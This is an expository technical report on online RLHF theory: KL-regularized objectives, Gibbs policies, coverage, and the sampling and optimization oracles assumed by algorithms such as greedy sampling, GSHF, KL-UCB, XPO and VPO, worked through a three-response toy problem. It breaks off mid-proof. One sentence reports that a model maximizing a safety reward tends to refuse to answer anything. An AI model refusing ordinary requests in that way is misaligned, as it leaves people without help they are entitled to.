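# Sampling and optimization oracles in the theory of online RLHF

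## Online preference learning with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to score either one, so the training data usually consist of comparisons. The trainer uses these comparisons to estimate a reward, a score for how good a response is, and then trains the model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. In offline RLHF, all the comparisons are collected before training begins, while in online RLHF, data collection alternates with training, and people compare responses generated by the model being trained.

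Theorists of online RLHF study regret, the total loss a learner accumulates compared with one that knew the best policy from the start. Some recent regret bounds are very good. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), for example, proves one that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. But the algorithm behind such a bound has to sample from a reweighted version of the starting model in every round, and the proofs usually treat this sampling as an oracle, a step assumed to be exact and to require no computation. For a language model, the sampling is inexact and takes computation, and how much of the theory still holds depends on details of the setup.

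### The protocol

The standard formulation is a contextual bandit, a sequence of one-shot decisions in which the learner sees a context, acts, and gets feedback only on the action it took. The context is a prompt x and the action is a whole response y. A policy π maps each prompt to a probability distribution over responses, so a language model is a policy. The base policy, π_ref, is the model before preference learning, typically the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning. Each round t goes as follows.

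1. A prompt x arrives from a fixed distribution.
2. The learner draws two responses, y¹ and y².
3. A rater says which of the two is better.
4. The learner refits its reward estimate to all the labels so far and works out the policy for the next round.

The label in step 3 is random, and the usual model for it is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every response has a true reward r(x,y), which the learner never sees, and that

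P(y¹ beats y²) = σ(r(x,y¹) − r(x,y²)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A toy problem will serve as the example throughout. It has one prompt and three possible responses, A, B and C. The base policy gives them probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and their true rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, so the base policy rarely produces the best response. Under Bradley-Terry, C beats A with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.731, while C beats B and B beats A with probability σ(0.5) ≈ 0.622 each. Even the best response therefore loses to the worst more than a quarter of the time. No comparison can be more lopsided than this if rewards lie between 0 and 1, as is usually assumed.

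In step 4, the learner picks the reward function from a class of candidates that makes the observed labels most probable (maximum likelihood). It does this by maximizing the sum over past rounds of log σ(R(x,winner) − R(x,loser)). If C has been compared with A 100 times and preferred 73 times, an unrestricted fit puts C's reward log(73/27) ≈ 0.995 above A's. Only the differences between rewards matter here, because adding the same constant to all three would not change any label probability. The proofs also need the true reward to be in the class. Wu and colleagues use a finite class, while Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, use rewards that are linear in d known features of the prompt and response. With either class, the learner can use past comparisons to estimate the rewards of responses it has never seen.

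Algorithms differ mostly in step 2. Wu and colleagues draw y¹ from the current policy and y² from the base policy. Xiong and colleagues use a "main agent", which follows the best policy that can be computed from the data so far, and an "enhancer", which serves only to make the comparison informative. The enhancer is either a fixed reference policy or a policy chosen for its uncertainty relative to the main agent, depending on how good the existing data are.

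The choice affects how much the first round reveals about the reward. In the algorithm of Wu and colleagues, the current policy starts as the base policy. On the toy problem, the two responses in the first round are therefore the same with probability 0.90² + 0.09² + 0.01² ≈ 0.82, in which case the label is a coin flip that carries no information about the reward. About 2% of rounds sampled this way compare C with a different response.

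Real pipelines process more than one prompt per round. Xiong and colleagues analyse batches of m prompts and cite production systems that went through the loop about once a week. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) let the learner observe numerical rewards instead of comparisons, though their main algorithm uses two responses per prompt and carries over to comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model is restrictive because a single reward scale cannot represent a rater population that tends to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Wu and colleagues also treat a general preference model without that restriction, where the target becomes the equilibrium of a two-player game.

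### Regularized value and regret

The learner's goal is not the highest reward. It is the highest regularized value,

J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β·E[KL(π(·|x)‖π_ref(·|x))],

where x comes from the prompt distribution and y from π. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence KL(π‖π_ref) is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts weight on things that the base policy rarely writes. The KL coefficient β > 0 sets the price.

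The KL penalty keeps the model from purely maximizing reward. Xiong and colleagues point out that a pure reward maximizer is typically deterministic, but a generative model should stay varied and faithful to its training. A pure maximizer also exploits errors in the learned reward. In one of their examples, a model that maximizes a safety reward tends to refuse to answer anything.

The toy problem uses β = 0.25 from here on. At this value, the KL penalty makes always giving the best response, C, worse than keeping the base policy. A policy that always answers C earns reward 1 and incurs a penalty of 0.25 × log(1/0.01) ≈ 1.151, for a value of about −0.151. The base policy incurs no penalty, so its value is its expected reward, 0.09 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.055.

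Regret over T rounds is the sum of the gaps,

Regret(T) = Σ_t [J(π_opt) − J(π_t)],

where π_opt maximizes J and π_t is the policy that produced y¹ in round t. The policy behind y² costs nothing, and Xiong and colleagues make use of this: their enhancer can explore as wildly as it likes without adding to the regret. Foster and colleagues use the word for something a little different, the gap J(π_opt) − J(π) of the one policy that the learner hands over at the end.

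Xiong and colleagues write η for the KL coefficient, while Wu and colleagues write η for its inverse. The toy problem has η = 0.25 in one notation and η = 4 in the other. Many bounds contain a factor like e^η, so mixing up the two notations changes what the bounds mean. All formulas here use β.

### The Gibbs policy

The maximizer of J has a closed form. Take any reward function f and define

π_f(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(f(x,y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x)·exp(f(x,y)/β).

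This is the Gibbs policy of the reward function f. It multiplies the base probability of each response by exp(f/β), then divides by the normalizing constant Z so that the probabilities add up to one. Z is the average of exp(f/β) under the base policy.

To see that π_f is optimal when the reward is f, fix a prompt and take logarithms of the definition. Rearranged, that gives

f(y) = β·log(π_f(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z.

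Now substitute this for the reward in the value of an arbitrary policy π:

J(π) = E_π[β·log(π_f(y)/π_ref(y)) − β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y))] + β·log Z.

The π_ref terms cancel, and what remains inside the expectation is −β·log(π(y)/π_f(y)). Therefore

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π_f).

Only the KL term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical (Gibbs' inequality), so π_f is the unique maximizer and the optimal value is β·log Z. With several prompts, the same argument applies to each separately, and the optimal value is the average of β·log Z(x). *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the training method of that name, gives essentially this derivation in its appendix. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, state the result with the assumption that π_ref gives every response positive probability,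 so that no policy has an infinite penalty.

Setting f to the true reward r gives the optimal policy, π_opt = π_r. The identity also shows that any policy π falls short of the optimal value by exactly β·KL(π‖π_r). Much of the regret theory depends on such explicit formulas. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) notes that recent reward-based work relies heavily on the closed-form Gibbs densities, which are special to the KL penalty, and examines whether similarly fast rates are possible with other penalties.

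In this literature, "Gibbs sampling" means drawing from the Gibbs distribution by any method. In statistics, the term refers to a Markov chain method that redraws one coordinate of a random vector at a time, conditional on all the others. Xiong and colleagues call their framework "Gibbs Sampling from Human Feedback" because its output policy is a Gibbs distribution, and the framework does not use the Markov chain method.

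### The toy problem, solved

With three responses the whole calculation fits in a table. The exponents are r/β = 0, 2 and 4.

| Response | Base probability | Reward | exp(r/β) | Base × exp(r/β) | Gibbs probability | Gibbs ÷ base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.426 | 0.47 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.5 | 7.389 | 0.665 | 0.315 | 3.50 |
| C | 0.01 | 1 | 54.598 | 0.546 | 0.259 | 25.9 |
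| Sum | 1 | | | Z ≈ 2.111 | 1 | |

The optimal value is β·log Z = 0.25 × log 2.111 ≈ 0.25 × 0.747 ≈ 0.187. Computing J directly from its definition gives the same value. The Gibbs policy has an average reward of 0.315 × 0.5 + 0.259 × 1 ≈ 0.416. Its KL divergence from the base policy is 0.426 × log 0.474 + 0.315 × log 3.50 + 0.259 × log 25.9 ≈ 0.917, so the KL penalty is 0.25 × 0.917 ≈ 0.229, and J ≈ 0.416 − 0.229 = 0.187.

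At this β, the KL penalty is strong enough that the optimal policy still chooses A, the worst response, most often. The Gibbs policy would choose C about 94% of the time at β = 0.1, but only about 2.5% of the time at β = 1.

A learner that keeps playing the base policy has regret 0.187 − 0.055 ≈ 0.132 per round. Suppose instead that the learner has the rewards of A and B right but underestimates C's reward, taking it to equal B's. Its Gibbs policy is then about (0.549, 0.406, 0.045), and by the identity above, its regret is about 0.041 per round. All of this regret comes from the reward estimate, since the learner samples exactly from its Gibbs policy.

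### The coverage coefficient

The last column of the table contains the number that will matter most for computational cost. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio of the optimal policy's probability to the base policy's,

C_cov = max over x and y of π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x),

and in the toy problem it is e⁴/2.111 ≈ 25.9, attained at C. Foster and colleagues read it informally as the number of responses one must draw from the base policy before high reward appears by chance. More precisely, if the optimal policy gives some set of responses probability p, the base policy gives it at least p/C_cov, so the expected wait for a member of that set is at most C_cov/p draws. For C this is 25.9/0.259 = 100 draws, which is exactly right for a response of probability 0.01.

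When rewards lie between 0 and 1, exp(r/β) is at most e^(1/β) and Z is at least 1, so C_cov is at most e^(1/β) for any base policy. Wu and colleagues prove that, for every Gibbs policy with such a reward, the ratio to the base policy lies between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β). At β = 0.25 the upper bound is 54.6, about twice the actual value of C_cov. At β = 0.1 it is roughly 22,000. C_cov stays far below that in the toy problem, because a response with base probability 0.01 cannot have a ratio above 100. A language model may give a good response a far smaller probability than 0.01, which allows a much larger ratio.

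The term "coverage coefficient" is not standard. Wu and colleagues use it to measure how well an offline dataset covers a pair of policies. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) includes a coverage coefficient of the base policy in its bound on the number of samples needed for learning. This report uses C_cov, as defined here, to measure computation.

### Why nobody can fill in the table for a language model

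Wang and colleagues assume a finite number K of possible responses, which makes Z a finite sum. For a language model, that sum has too many terms for any computer to add up. Foster and colleagues describe responses as sequences of H tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so K is the vocabulary size to the power H. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses 100 tokens long, K is about 10^470. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) describes Z as "in general challenging to compute", which understates the difficulty.

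One can instead estimate Z from samples, since it is an average under the base policy, which is easy to sample from. But rare responses can contribute much of that average. In the toy problem, C contributes 26% of Z but appears in only 1% of draws. Ten draws miss it about 90% of the time, and when they do, the estimate averages about 1.58 instead of the true value of 2.11.

Drawing from π_f poses a related problem. A language model can write one token at a time because it has a probability for each next token given the text so far. The factor exp(f/β), however, depends on the finished response. Computing the probability that π_f begins with a given token requires averaging exp(f/β) over everything that could follow it, which is another sum of exponential size. Foster and colleagues note that π_f may therefore have no explicit token-by-token factorization, even when the base policy has one.

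For any response the learner already has, computing π_ref(y|x) exp(f(x,y)/β) still takes only one evaluation each of the base model and the reward estimate. The ratio of two Gibbs probabilities also takes little compute, because Z cancels. For example, C is 0.546/0.900 ≈ 0.61 times as likely as A. *Direct Preference Optimization* uses the same cancellation to fit a policy to comparisons without computing Z.

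An exact draw is possible, but it cannot be made by listing the responses, and the other methods require samples. Xiong and colleagues defer this problem by assuming a policy improvement oracle, which takes any reward function and returns its Gibbs policy.

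## The oracles and the algorithms that call them

The policy improvement oracle is the best known of the steps that regret analyses assume an algorithm can perform, but most algorithms need others too. Between rounds of labeling, an algorithm may have to fit a reward function exactly, find the policy that the data are least informative about, minimize a loss with several local minima, or solve a game. The difficulty of each step depends mostly on the space the algorithm has to search.

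### Fitting the reward

Nearly every update starts with a fit to the labels, and the proofs assume that the learner finds the exact maximum-likelihood estimate. This is the mildest of the assumptions. The log-likelihood has one term per comparison, so computing it requires the reward only at responses that people have already compared. If rewards are linear in d known features, each term is log σ of a linear function of the parameters and is therefore concave. The sum is also concave, so a gradient method cannot get stuck at an inferior local maximum.

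The assumption is stronger for other reward classes. The regret bounds for a finite class of N candidates contain log N, while trying every candidate takes N evaluations of the likelihood. For 2^100 candidates, log N is only about 69, but no computer can evaluate them all. With a neural network as the reward model, the likelihood is not concave, so the optimizer may stop at parameters that don't maximize it.

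### Policy improvement

The policy improvement oracle of Xiong and colleagues takes any reward function and returns its Gibbs policy for every prompt. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* calls the same step a planning oracle, but defines it only for reward functions in the learner's class. Both oracles return a complete distribution over responses, although an algorithm usually needs only one or two samples from it.

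The greedy sampling of Wu and colleagues calls this oracle once per round, on the fitted reward, and needs nothing else apart from the fit. The algorithm in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* also does without an exploration bonus. It collects data in two stages and relies on the base policy to cover the response space. To come within ε of the optimal value it needs a number of samples of order

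max(D²/β², 1/(βε))·log N.

Here D² is the largest possible ratio of two candidate rewards' squared difference at a single response to their average squared difference under the base policy. In the toy problem, with numerical rewards and no restriction on the reward function, two candidates can differ at C alone, which has base probability 0.01, so D² = 100. Ignoring constants, the first term is 1,600, and the second exceeds it only when ε is below 0.0025.

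The usual practical substitute is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a general reinforcement learning algorithm. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as a loop in which the model samples responses, receives the learned reward adjusted by a KL penalty, and takes an update step. PPO therefore approximately optimizes the regularized value. Another substitute, used by Xiong and colleagues, is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* lists rejection sampling among the methods that can approximate the oracle efficiently. That is optimistic, since rejection sampling needs more computation as the Gibbs policy moves away from the base policy.

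### The Gibbs policy of reward plus bonus

A learner that always plays the Gibbs policy of its current estimate can take a long time to correct an underestimate of a rare response's reward. In *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) therefore add a bonus to the estimate wherever the data leave it uncertain. Their algorithm, KL-UCB (UCB stands for "upper confidence bound"), fits observed numerical rewards by least squares. They remark that known techniques would extend the results to comparisons.

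They define the uncertainty at a prompt x and response y as

U(x,y) = max over R₁, R₂ of |R₁(x,y) − R₂(x,y)| / √(λ + Σ_i (R₁(x_i,y_i) − R₂(x_i,y_i))²),

where R₁ and R₂ range over the candidates that still fit the data, the sum runs over past rounds, and λ is a positive constant. U is large when two candidates that agree on everything so far can still disagree about y. The bonus is b = min(1, w·U), with the constant w large enough that the estimate plus the bonus is, with high probability, at least the true reward everywhere. In every round the algorithm asks the planning oracle for

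π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp((R̂(x,y) + b(x,y))/β),

where R̂ is the least-squares estimate.

The learner in the toy problem that estimates the three rewards as 0, 0.5 and 0.5 might add bonuses of 0.05 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.8 for C, which it has rarely seen. Its optimistic rewards are then 0.05, 0.6 and 1.3, and its policy is about (0.28, 0.25, 0.46). It plays C about ten times as often as the greedy policy, which plays C with probability 0.045. Its regret in that round is also lower, about 0.025 compared with 0.041 for the greedy policy, but a bonus this large on a bad response would have raised the regret.

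Zhao and colleagues prove a regret bound of order (1/β)·d_E·log(NT/δ), with probability at least 1 − δ. Here d_E is the eluder dimension, which limits how often a model that fits the past data can be badly wrong on new data. Earlier analyses gave regret of order √T in this setting.

KL-UCB uses the same kind of oracle as greedy sampling, but gives it a harder input. The sum R̂ + b generally lies outside the reward class, so the narrower definition of the planning oracle does not cover it. The sum can also be as large as 2, although rewards are at most 1. This raises the maximum ratio of the policy to the base policy from e^(1/β) to e^(2/β), or from 55 to about 3,000 at β = 0.25. The algorithm must also compute U, which requires maximizing over pairs of functions. For linear rewards, U has a simple upper bound, √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ), where φ is the feature vector of the response and Σ summarizes the features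 seen so far, but no such formula is known for neural networks.

### The search for a second policy

Xiong and colleagues leave the reward estimate alone and put the exploration into the second response. In their algorithm, online iterative GSHF (from "Gibbs Sampling from Human Feedback"), the main agent plays the Gibbs policy π_t of the fitted reward. Unless the existing data are diverse enough for a fixed reference policy to serve as the enhancer, the enhancer is the solution of a constrained problem:

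maximize w·Σ_i ‖φ(x_i,π) − φ(x_i,π_t)‖ over policies π, subject to β·E[KL(π‖π_t)] being no larger than the quantity maximized.

In this formula, φ(x,π) is the average feature vector of a response drawn from π, the sum runs over the prompts in the current batch, and the norm is ‖v‖ = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v). The matrix Σ accumulates the feature differences of past comparisons, so the norm is small in directions that the comparisons have tested often. The constraint lets the enhancer move far from the main agent only if doing so gains enough information.

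Suppose each response in the toy problem has its own feature, and the learner has compared A with B 100 times but has never seen C. With λ = 1 and one comparison per batch, the norm of the difference is about 0.10 between A and B and about 1.23 between A and C. The learner therefore learns far more from an enhancer that shifts probability toward C than from one that shifts it toward B.

The policy improvement oracle cannot carry out this search. Starting from π_t, moving a little probability from A to C gives the same uncertainty as moving the same amount from C to A, because a vector and its negative have the same norm. An expected reward would rise with one move and fall with the other, so no choice of reward function reproduces the objective. The search also maximizes a convex function, which can have many local maxima, while the regularized value is concave in the policy and has only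 one.

If both steps are solved exactly, at least one of the main agent's policies is within ε of the optimal value after about d log d batches. The algorithm uses on the order of d²/(γ²ε²) comparisons in total, up to logarithmic factors, where γ is the slope of σ at the largest parameter norm B that the class allows. A large B makes γ small and so increases the number of comparisons, because raters who almost always agree reveal little about the size of a reward difference.

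Xiong and colleagues concede that the enhancer is hard to compute for neural networks and suggest heuristics: a checkpoint from a different point in training, a different sampling temperature, or the best of several responses from the main agent. In an experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, they used DPO in place of the policy improvement oracle, the base policy as the enhancer, and a larger reward model in place of human raters. After three iterations the average reward was 2.67, against 2.15 for offline DPO with the same number of labels. The experiment supports the iterative scheme, but it did not use the uncertainty search.

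### One loss for fitting and exploring

Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, build the optimism into the fit, and so avoid computing an uncertainty at all. Their method, VPO, chooses the reward that minimizes

−(log-likelihood of the labels) − α·J_max(r),

where J_max(r) is the best regularized value available if r is the true reward, and α > 0 sets the strength of the incentive. Among rewards that explain the labels about equally well, the fit then favours those that promise the most.

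As it stands this has two problems. Comparisons do not determine the constant in the reward, so the fit could raise J_max without limit by adding to every reward. The authors fix the constant by requiring r to average zero under a chosen calibration policy π_cal. The other problem is that J_max is the average of β·log Z, which nobody can compute. But for any Gibbs policy, r(y) = β·log(π_r(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z at every response y. Averaging both sides over π_cal makes the left side zero, which leaves

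J_max(r) = −β·E_cal[log π_r(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)].

Z has gone, and the reward now appears only through its Gibbs policy. Writing the likelihood in terms of the policy as well, and dropping a constant, gives a loss on policies:

−Σ log σ(β·log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − β·log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))) + αβ·E_cal[log π(y|x)],

where y⁺ and y⁻ are the winner and loser of a comparison. The first term is the DPO loss. The second penalizes probability on responses that π_cal tends to write, and so pushes the policy elsewhere.

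Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) independently arrived at nearly the same loss in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*. In each round, their algorithm, XPO, draws one response from the current policy and one from the base policy. Its loss is the DPO loss plus α times the summed log-probabilities of the base policy's responses. The paper also shows why such a term is needed. For any β below about 0.087, there is a problem with two responses on which online DPO without the term can stay at least 1/8 short of the optimal value for ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds, or about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01.

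The oracle here exactly minimizes the loss over a policy class. One call replaces the fit, the bonus and the policy improvement step, but the added term makes the minimization hard. For linear softmax policies, which are Gibbs policies whose rewards are linear in the features, the DPO loss is convex in the parameters because Z cancels from each comparison and leaves a linear function inside σ. Z does not cancel in the added term, which contributes −log Z. This contribution is concave, so the full loss can have several local minima.

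This already happens in the toy problem. Suppose the added term penalizes the log-probability of A, A's estimated reward is fixed at 0, and the estimates for B and C are nonnegative and sum to 1. The log-probability of A is −1.87 when B's estimate is 1 and −0.53 when C's estimate is 1, but it peaks at −0.40 when B's estimate is about 0.22. A gradient method that starts with C's estimate near 1 stays there and never finds the lower value at the other end. Foster and colleagues note that for linear softmax policies, nobody knows whether XPO's loss can be minimized in polynomial time, even with few responses.

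Given the exact minimizer, XPO needs about d²/ε² samples for linear softmax policies, whether or not the base policy covers good responses. Mei and colleagues prove regret bounds for linear rewards that match the standard rates in reinforcement learning. Xie and colleagues object that the bounds in the first version of that work grow exponentially in the KL parameter, while their own do not.

### The equilibrium of a preference model

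Without the Bradley-Terry assumption there may be no reward for an oracle to take as input. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, fit a function P(y,y′), the probability that y beats y′, and treat alignment as a game between two policies. The first player maximizes, and the second minimizes,

E[P(y¹,y²)] − β·KL(π¹‖π_ref) + β·KL(π²‖π_ref).

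Their Nash equilibrium oracle takes an estimated P and returns a policy such that, when both players use it, neither gains by switching to another. This equilibrium is unique.

Against a fixed opponent π, the best reply is a Gibbs policy whose reward is P(y,π), the probability that y beats a response drawn from π. Since the opponent in equilibrium is the policy itself, the oracle must return a solution of

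π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(P(y,π)/β),

in which the unknown policy appears on both sides. In the toy problem the solution is about (0.84, 0.14, 0.02), much closer to the base policy than the reward-based optimum of (0.43, 0.32, 0.26). C's reward exceeds A's by 1, but its chance of beating A exceeds one half by only 0.23, so the same β weighs more heavily. Ye and colleagues observe that replacing P by its log-odds would bring back the reward-based problem whenever Bradley-Terry holds.

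A policy improvement oracle returns the best reply to a given opponent, but repeating that step may not lead to the equilibrium. Suppose A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, with a uniform base policy and β = 0.25. By symmetry, the equilibrium gives each response probability 1/3. The best reply to (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) is about (0.33, 0.27, 0.40), and the best reply to that is about (0.25, 0.38, 0.37). The most likely response changes each time, and each reply is further from the equilibrium than the policy it answers. Finding the equilibrium takes a different procedure, and Ye and colleagues suggest a self-play training method.

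Their algorithm again explores by using an enhancer that maximizes uncertainty relative to the main agent. They chose this over an optimistic estimate to keep the main agent's computation manageable.

### The algorithms side by side

The guarantees below hold with high probability and omit constants and most logarithms. In the last row, d_P is the analogue of the eluder dimension for preference functions.

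| Algorithm | Oracle, besides any reward or preference fit | How often | Stated guarantee | Proposed in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online iterative GSHF (Xiong and colleagues) | Policy improvement; constrained search for the enhancer | Once per batch | Gap ε after d²/(γ²ε²) comparisons | PPO or DPO; a model variant or best-of-n as enhancer |
| KL-UCB (Zhao and colleagues) | Policy improvement on reward plus bonus | Every round | Regret (1/β)·d_E·log(NT) | None given |
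| XPO (Xie and colleagues) | Exact minimizer of the exploratory loss | Every round | Gap ε after d²/ε² samples for linear softmax policies | Gradient training on the same loss |
| VPO (Mei and colleagues) | Exact minimizer of the value-incentivized loss | Every iteration | Standard reinforcement learning rates for linear rewards | Gradient training on the policy form of the loss |
| Optimistic equilibrium learning (Ye and colleagues) | Nash equilibrium; search for the enhancer | Once per batch | ε-approximate equilibrium after d_P²/ε² comparisons | Self-play training; best of four responses as enhancer |

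### What the oracles separate, and what they hide

Oracles are useful because they let theorists study how many labels a problem requires without first settling how to compute anything. Labels are often scarcer than computation, as Foster and colleagues accept even though they criticize the earlier algorithms. The number of labels required is also known fairly precisely. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* proves that, for small ε, some problems require at least on the order of log N/(βε) rounds, however much computation the algorithm uses. KL-UCB's guarantee, restated as a number of samples, is about d_E·log N/(βε), which is larger by little more than a factor of the eluder dimension, d_E.

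Oracles also make a theory modular. Xiong and colleagues can use PPO, DPO or a later method in the same framework, and their sample bound depends on the complexity of the reward, not that of the language model.

The objection is that, for a language model, the omitted computation may be the dominant part. Foster and colleagues divide earlier exploration methods into those that must enumerate an exponentially large response space, such as GSHF, and those with non-convex losses that nobody knows how to minimize efficiently, such as XPO and VPO. A regret bound doesn't measure the computation either kind requires. For example, if β falls from 0.25 to 0.1, the 1/β factor in KL-UCB's bound grows by a factor of 2.5, while the ceiling on C_cov, which is not reflected in the bound, grows by a factor of about 400, from 55 to 22,000.

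The label bounds still hold for labels, but the objection weakens any ranking of algorithms by regret alone, because the algorithm with the smaller regret may also call the oracle that needs more computation.

### Oracles that return one response

Foster and colleagues also use an oracle, but they limit each call to a small operation so that the calls can be counted. Their definitions use linear softmax policies π_θ, where θ is the parameter vector of the reward.

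- The strong sampling oracle takes a prompt x and any permitted θ, and returns one response y drawn from π_θ together with its features φ(x,y).
- The weak sampling oracle takes only a prompt, and returns one response drawn from the base policy together with its features.

The learner knows the features of a response only after an oracle returns it, and it can request rewards only for responses it has drawn. Neither oracle reveals the probability of a response. An algorithm's computation is measured by the number of oracle calls, which is counted separately from the number of reward labels.

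In the toy problem, the weak oracle returns C once in 100 calls on average, while the strong oracle, given the true reward, returns it about once in four. But the strong oracle assumes away much of the same difficulty as the policy improvement oracle, since each call is an exact draw from a Gibbs policy. It also does not cover everything the algorithms above require, because KL-UCB's bonus is not linear in the features, so its policy is usually not a linear softmax policy. The weak oracle assumes only that the base model can generate text. Foster and colleagues design their own algorithm for the weak oracle and prove that their lower bounds hold even for learners with the strong one.

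### Sampling is not maximizing

Research on linear bandits, where rewards are linear and nothing penalizes distance from a base policy, has long used a different oracle for large response spaces. Given parameters θ, this oracle returns the response with the highest score ⟨θ, φ(x,y)⟩, the inner product of the parameters and the features. Foster and colleagues point out that when the set of feature vectors is convex, sampling and maximizing are in a certain sense equivalent up to polynomial factors, but that they are not equivalent in general.

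If the toy problem has a single feature equal to the reward (0 for A, 0.5 for B and 1 for C), the arg-max oracle returns C for every positive θ and A for every negative θ. It never has to return B, whose feature lies between the other two, even though B has 31.5% of the Gibbs policy's probability. Adding a million more responses like B would change the Gibbs policy greatly without changing the oracle's answers. This cannot happen when the feature set is convex, because the extreme points that a maximizer finds determine the rest of the set.

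One can sample exactly from the Gibbs policy by adding independent Gumbel noise to the logarithm of each response's Gibbs weight and choosing the response with the highest total. But this requires a separate noise term for every response, while the arg-max oracle accepts only d numbers.

Going from sampling to maximizing is no easier. A strong oracle that accepted any θ could act as a maximizer, because multiplying θ by a large enough factor concentrates π_θ on the best response. The definition of the strong oracle rules this out by restricting θ to a bounded set. Suppose, for example, the base policy is uniform over 10^470 responses and the best one scores 0.1 above all the others. At β = 0.25, θ must be multiplied by about 2,700 to give the best response a 50% chance of appearing.

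## How an inexact oracle enters the regret

In each round t of greedy sampling, the learner fits a reward f̂_t to the data and plays the corresponding Gibbs policy π̂_t. Some steps in the proof that this works hold for any policy, but others require the learner to play exactly π̂_t.

Wang and colleagues give the simplest version, for numerical rewards. The learner draws one response per round, observes a random score between 0 and 1 whose mean is the true reward r, and fits f̂_t by least squares over N candidate reward functions with values in the same range. The estimation error is Δ_t = f̂_t − r. The formulas below are for a single prompt, and averaging them over prompts gives the general case.

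### From regret to squared error

The proof starts from the identity derived earlier for the gap between any policy π and the optimal value,

J(π_opt) − J(π) = β·KL(π‖π_opt).

This identity doesn't require π to be a Gibbs policy.

The proof then has to relate the divergence to the reward error. Let π_s be the Gibbs policy of r + sΔ_t, so that π_s moves from π_opt to π̂_t as s goes from 0 to 1, and let L(s) be the logarithm of its normalizing constant. The derivative L′(s) is the mean of Δ_t under π_s divided by β, and L″(s) is the variance divided by β². Since log(π̂_t/π_opt) = Δ_t/β − L(1) + L(0), averaging under π̂_t gives KL(π̂_t‖π_opt) = L′(1) − L(1) + L(0). By integration by parts, this is the integral of s·L″(s), so

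β·KL(π̂_t‖π_opt) = (1/β)·∫₀¹ s·Var_s(Δ_t) ds.

Wu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both use the mean value theorem instead, which leads to the slightly looser bound

J(π_opt) − J(π̂_t) ≤ (1/β)·E_π′[Δ_t²],

where π′ is the Gibbs policy of some reward between r and f̂_t. In the toy problem, the learner that estimates C's reward as 0.5 instead of 1 has regret 0.041, and this bound comes to about 0.16.

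With the KL penalty, the regret is quadratic in the error, so an error ten times smaller causes roughly a hundred times less regret. Without the penalty, the regret is proportional to the error, and the standard regret rate is √T.

This step needs an exact oracle because it uses the identity log(π̂_t/π_opt) = Δ_t/β + constant, which is true only if the learner plays the Gibbs policy of its own estimate.

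### From past data to the current error

The data limit how wrong the estimate can be. Wang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every round t from 2 to T satisfies

Σ_{i<t} E_{π_i}[Δ_t²] ≤ 72·log(2NT³/δ),

where π_i is the policy that the learner played in round i. The true reward is one of the candidates, so the least-squares fit has a total squared loss no larger than that of r. A candidate that was badly wrong on the sampled responses would almost certainly have a larger loss, and there are only N candidates to rule out. The lemma holds for any sequence of policies, so an inexact oracle does no harm here.

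However, the lemma controls the error under past policies, while the regret depends on the error under π′. The bounded ratio of Gibbs policies connects the two. Each Gibbs policy with a reward between 0 and 1 stays within a factor e^(1/β) of the base policy in both directions, so π′ gives no response more than e^(2/β) times the probability that π_i gives it. The error under π′ is therefore at most e^(2/β) times the error under each past policy, and averaging over the t − 1 past rounds gives

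E_π′[Δ_t²] ≤ 72·e^(2/β)·log(2NT³/δ)/(t − 1).

Exactness matters again here because the policy from every earlier round must have given each response at least a fixed fraction of the probability that π′ gives it. A Gibbs policy always satisfies this condition, but an approximation to it may not.

Summing over rounds is the last step. Because 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(T − 1) is at most 1 + log T,

Regret(T) ≤ 1/β + (72/β)·e^(2/β)·(1 + log T)·log(2NT³/δ).

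The bound grows slowly, like (log T)², but the factor in front of the logarithms is about 860,000 at β = 0.25. In the toy problem, a learner that always plays the base policy incurs regret of 0.132 per round. With 100 candidates and δ = 0.05, the bound exceeds that learner's total regret until about 12 billion rounds. The theorem establishes a growth rate, but its constants are far too large to predict the regret of a real run.

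### The same proof with comparisons

Comparisons give information only about differences between rewards, so Wu and colleagues subtract from f̂_t its average error under the base policy, which leaves the Gibbs policy unchanged. The error at a response y is then the average of Δ_t(y) − Δ_t(y²) over responses y² from the base policy. Their algorithm draws the second response of each comparison from the base policy, so its labels give information about this average.

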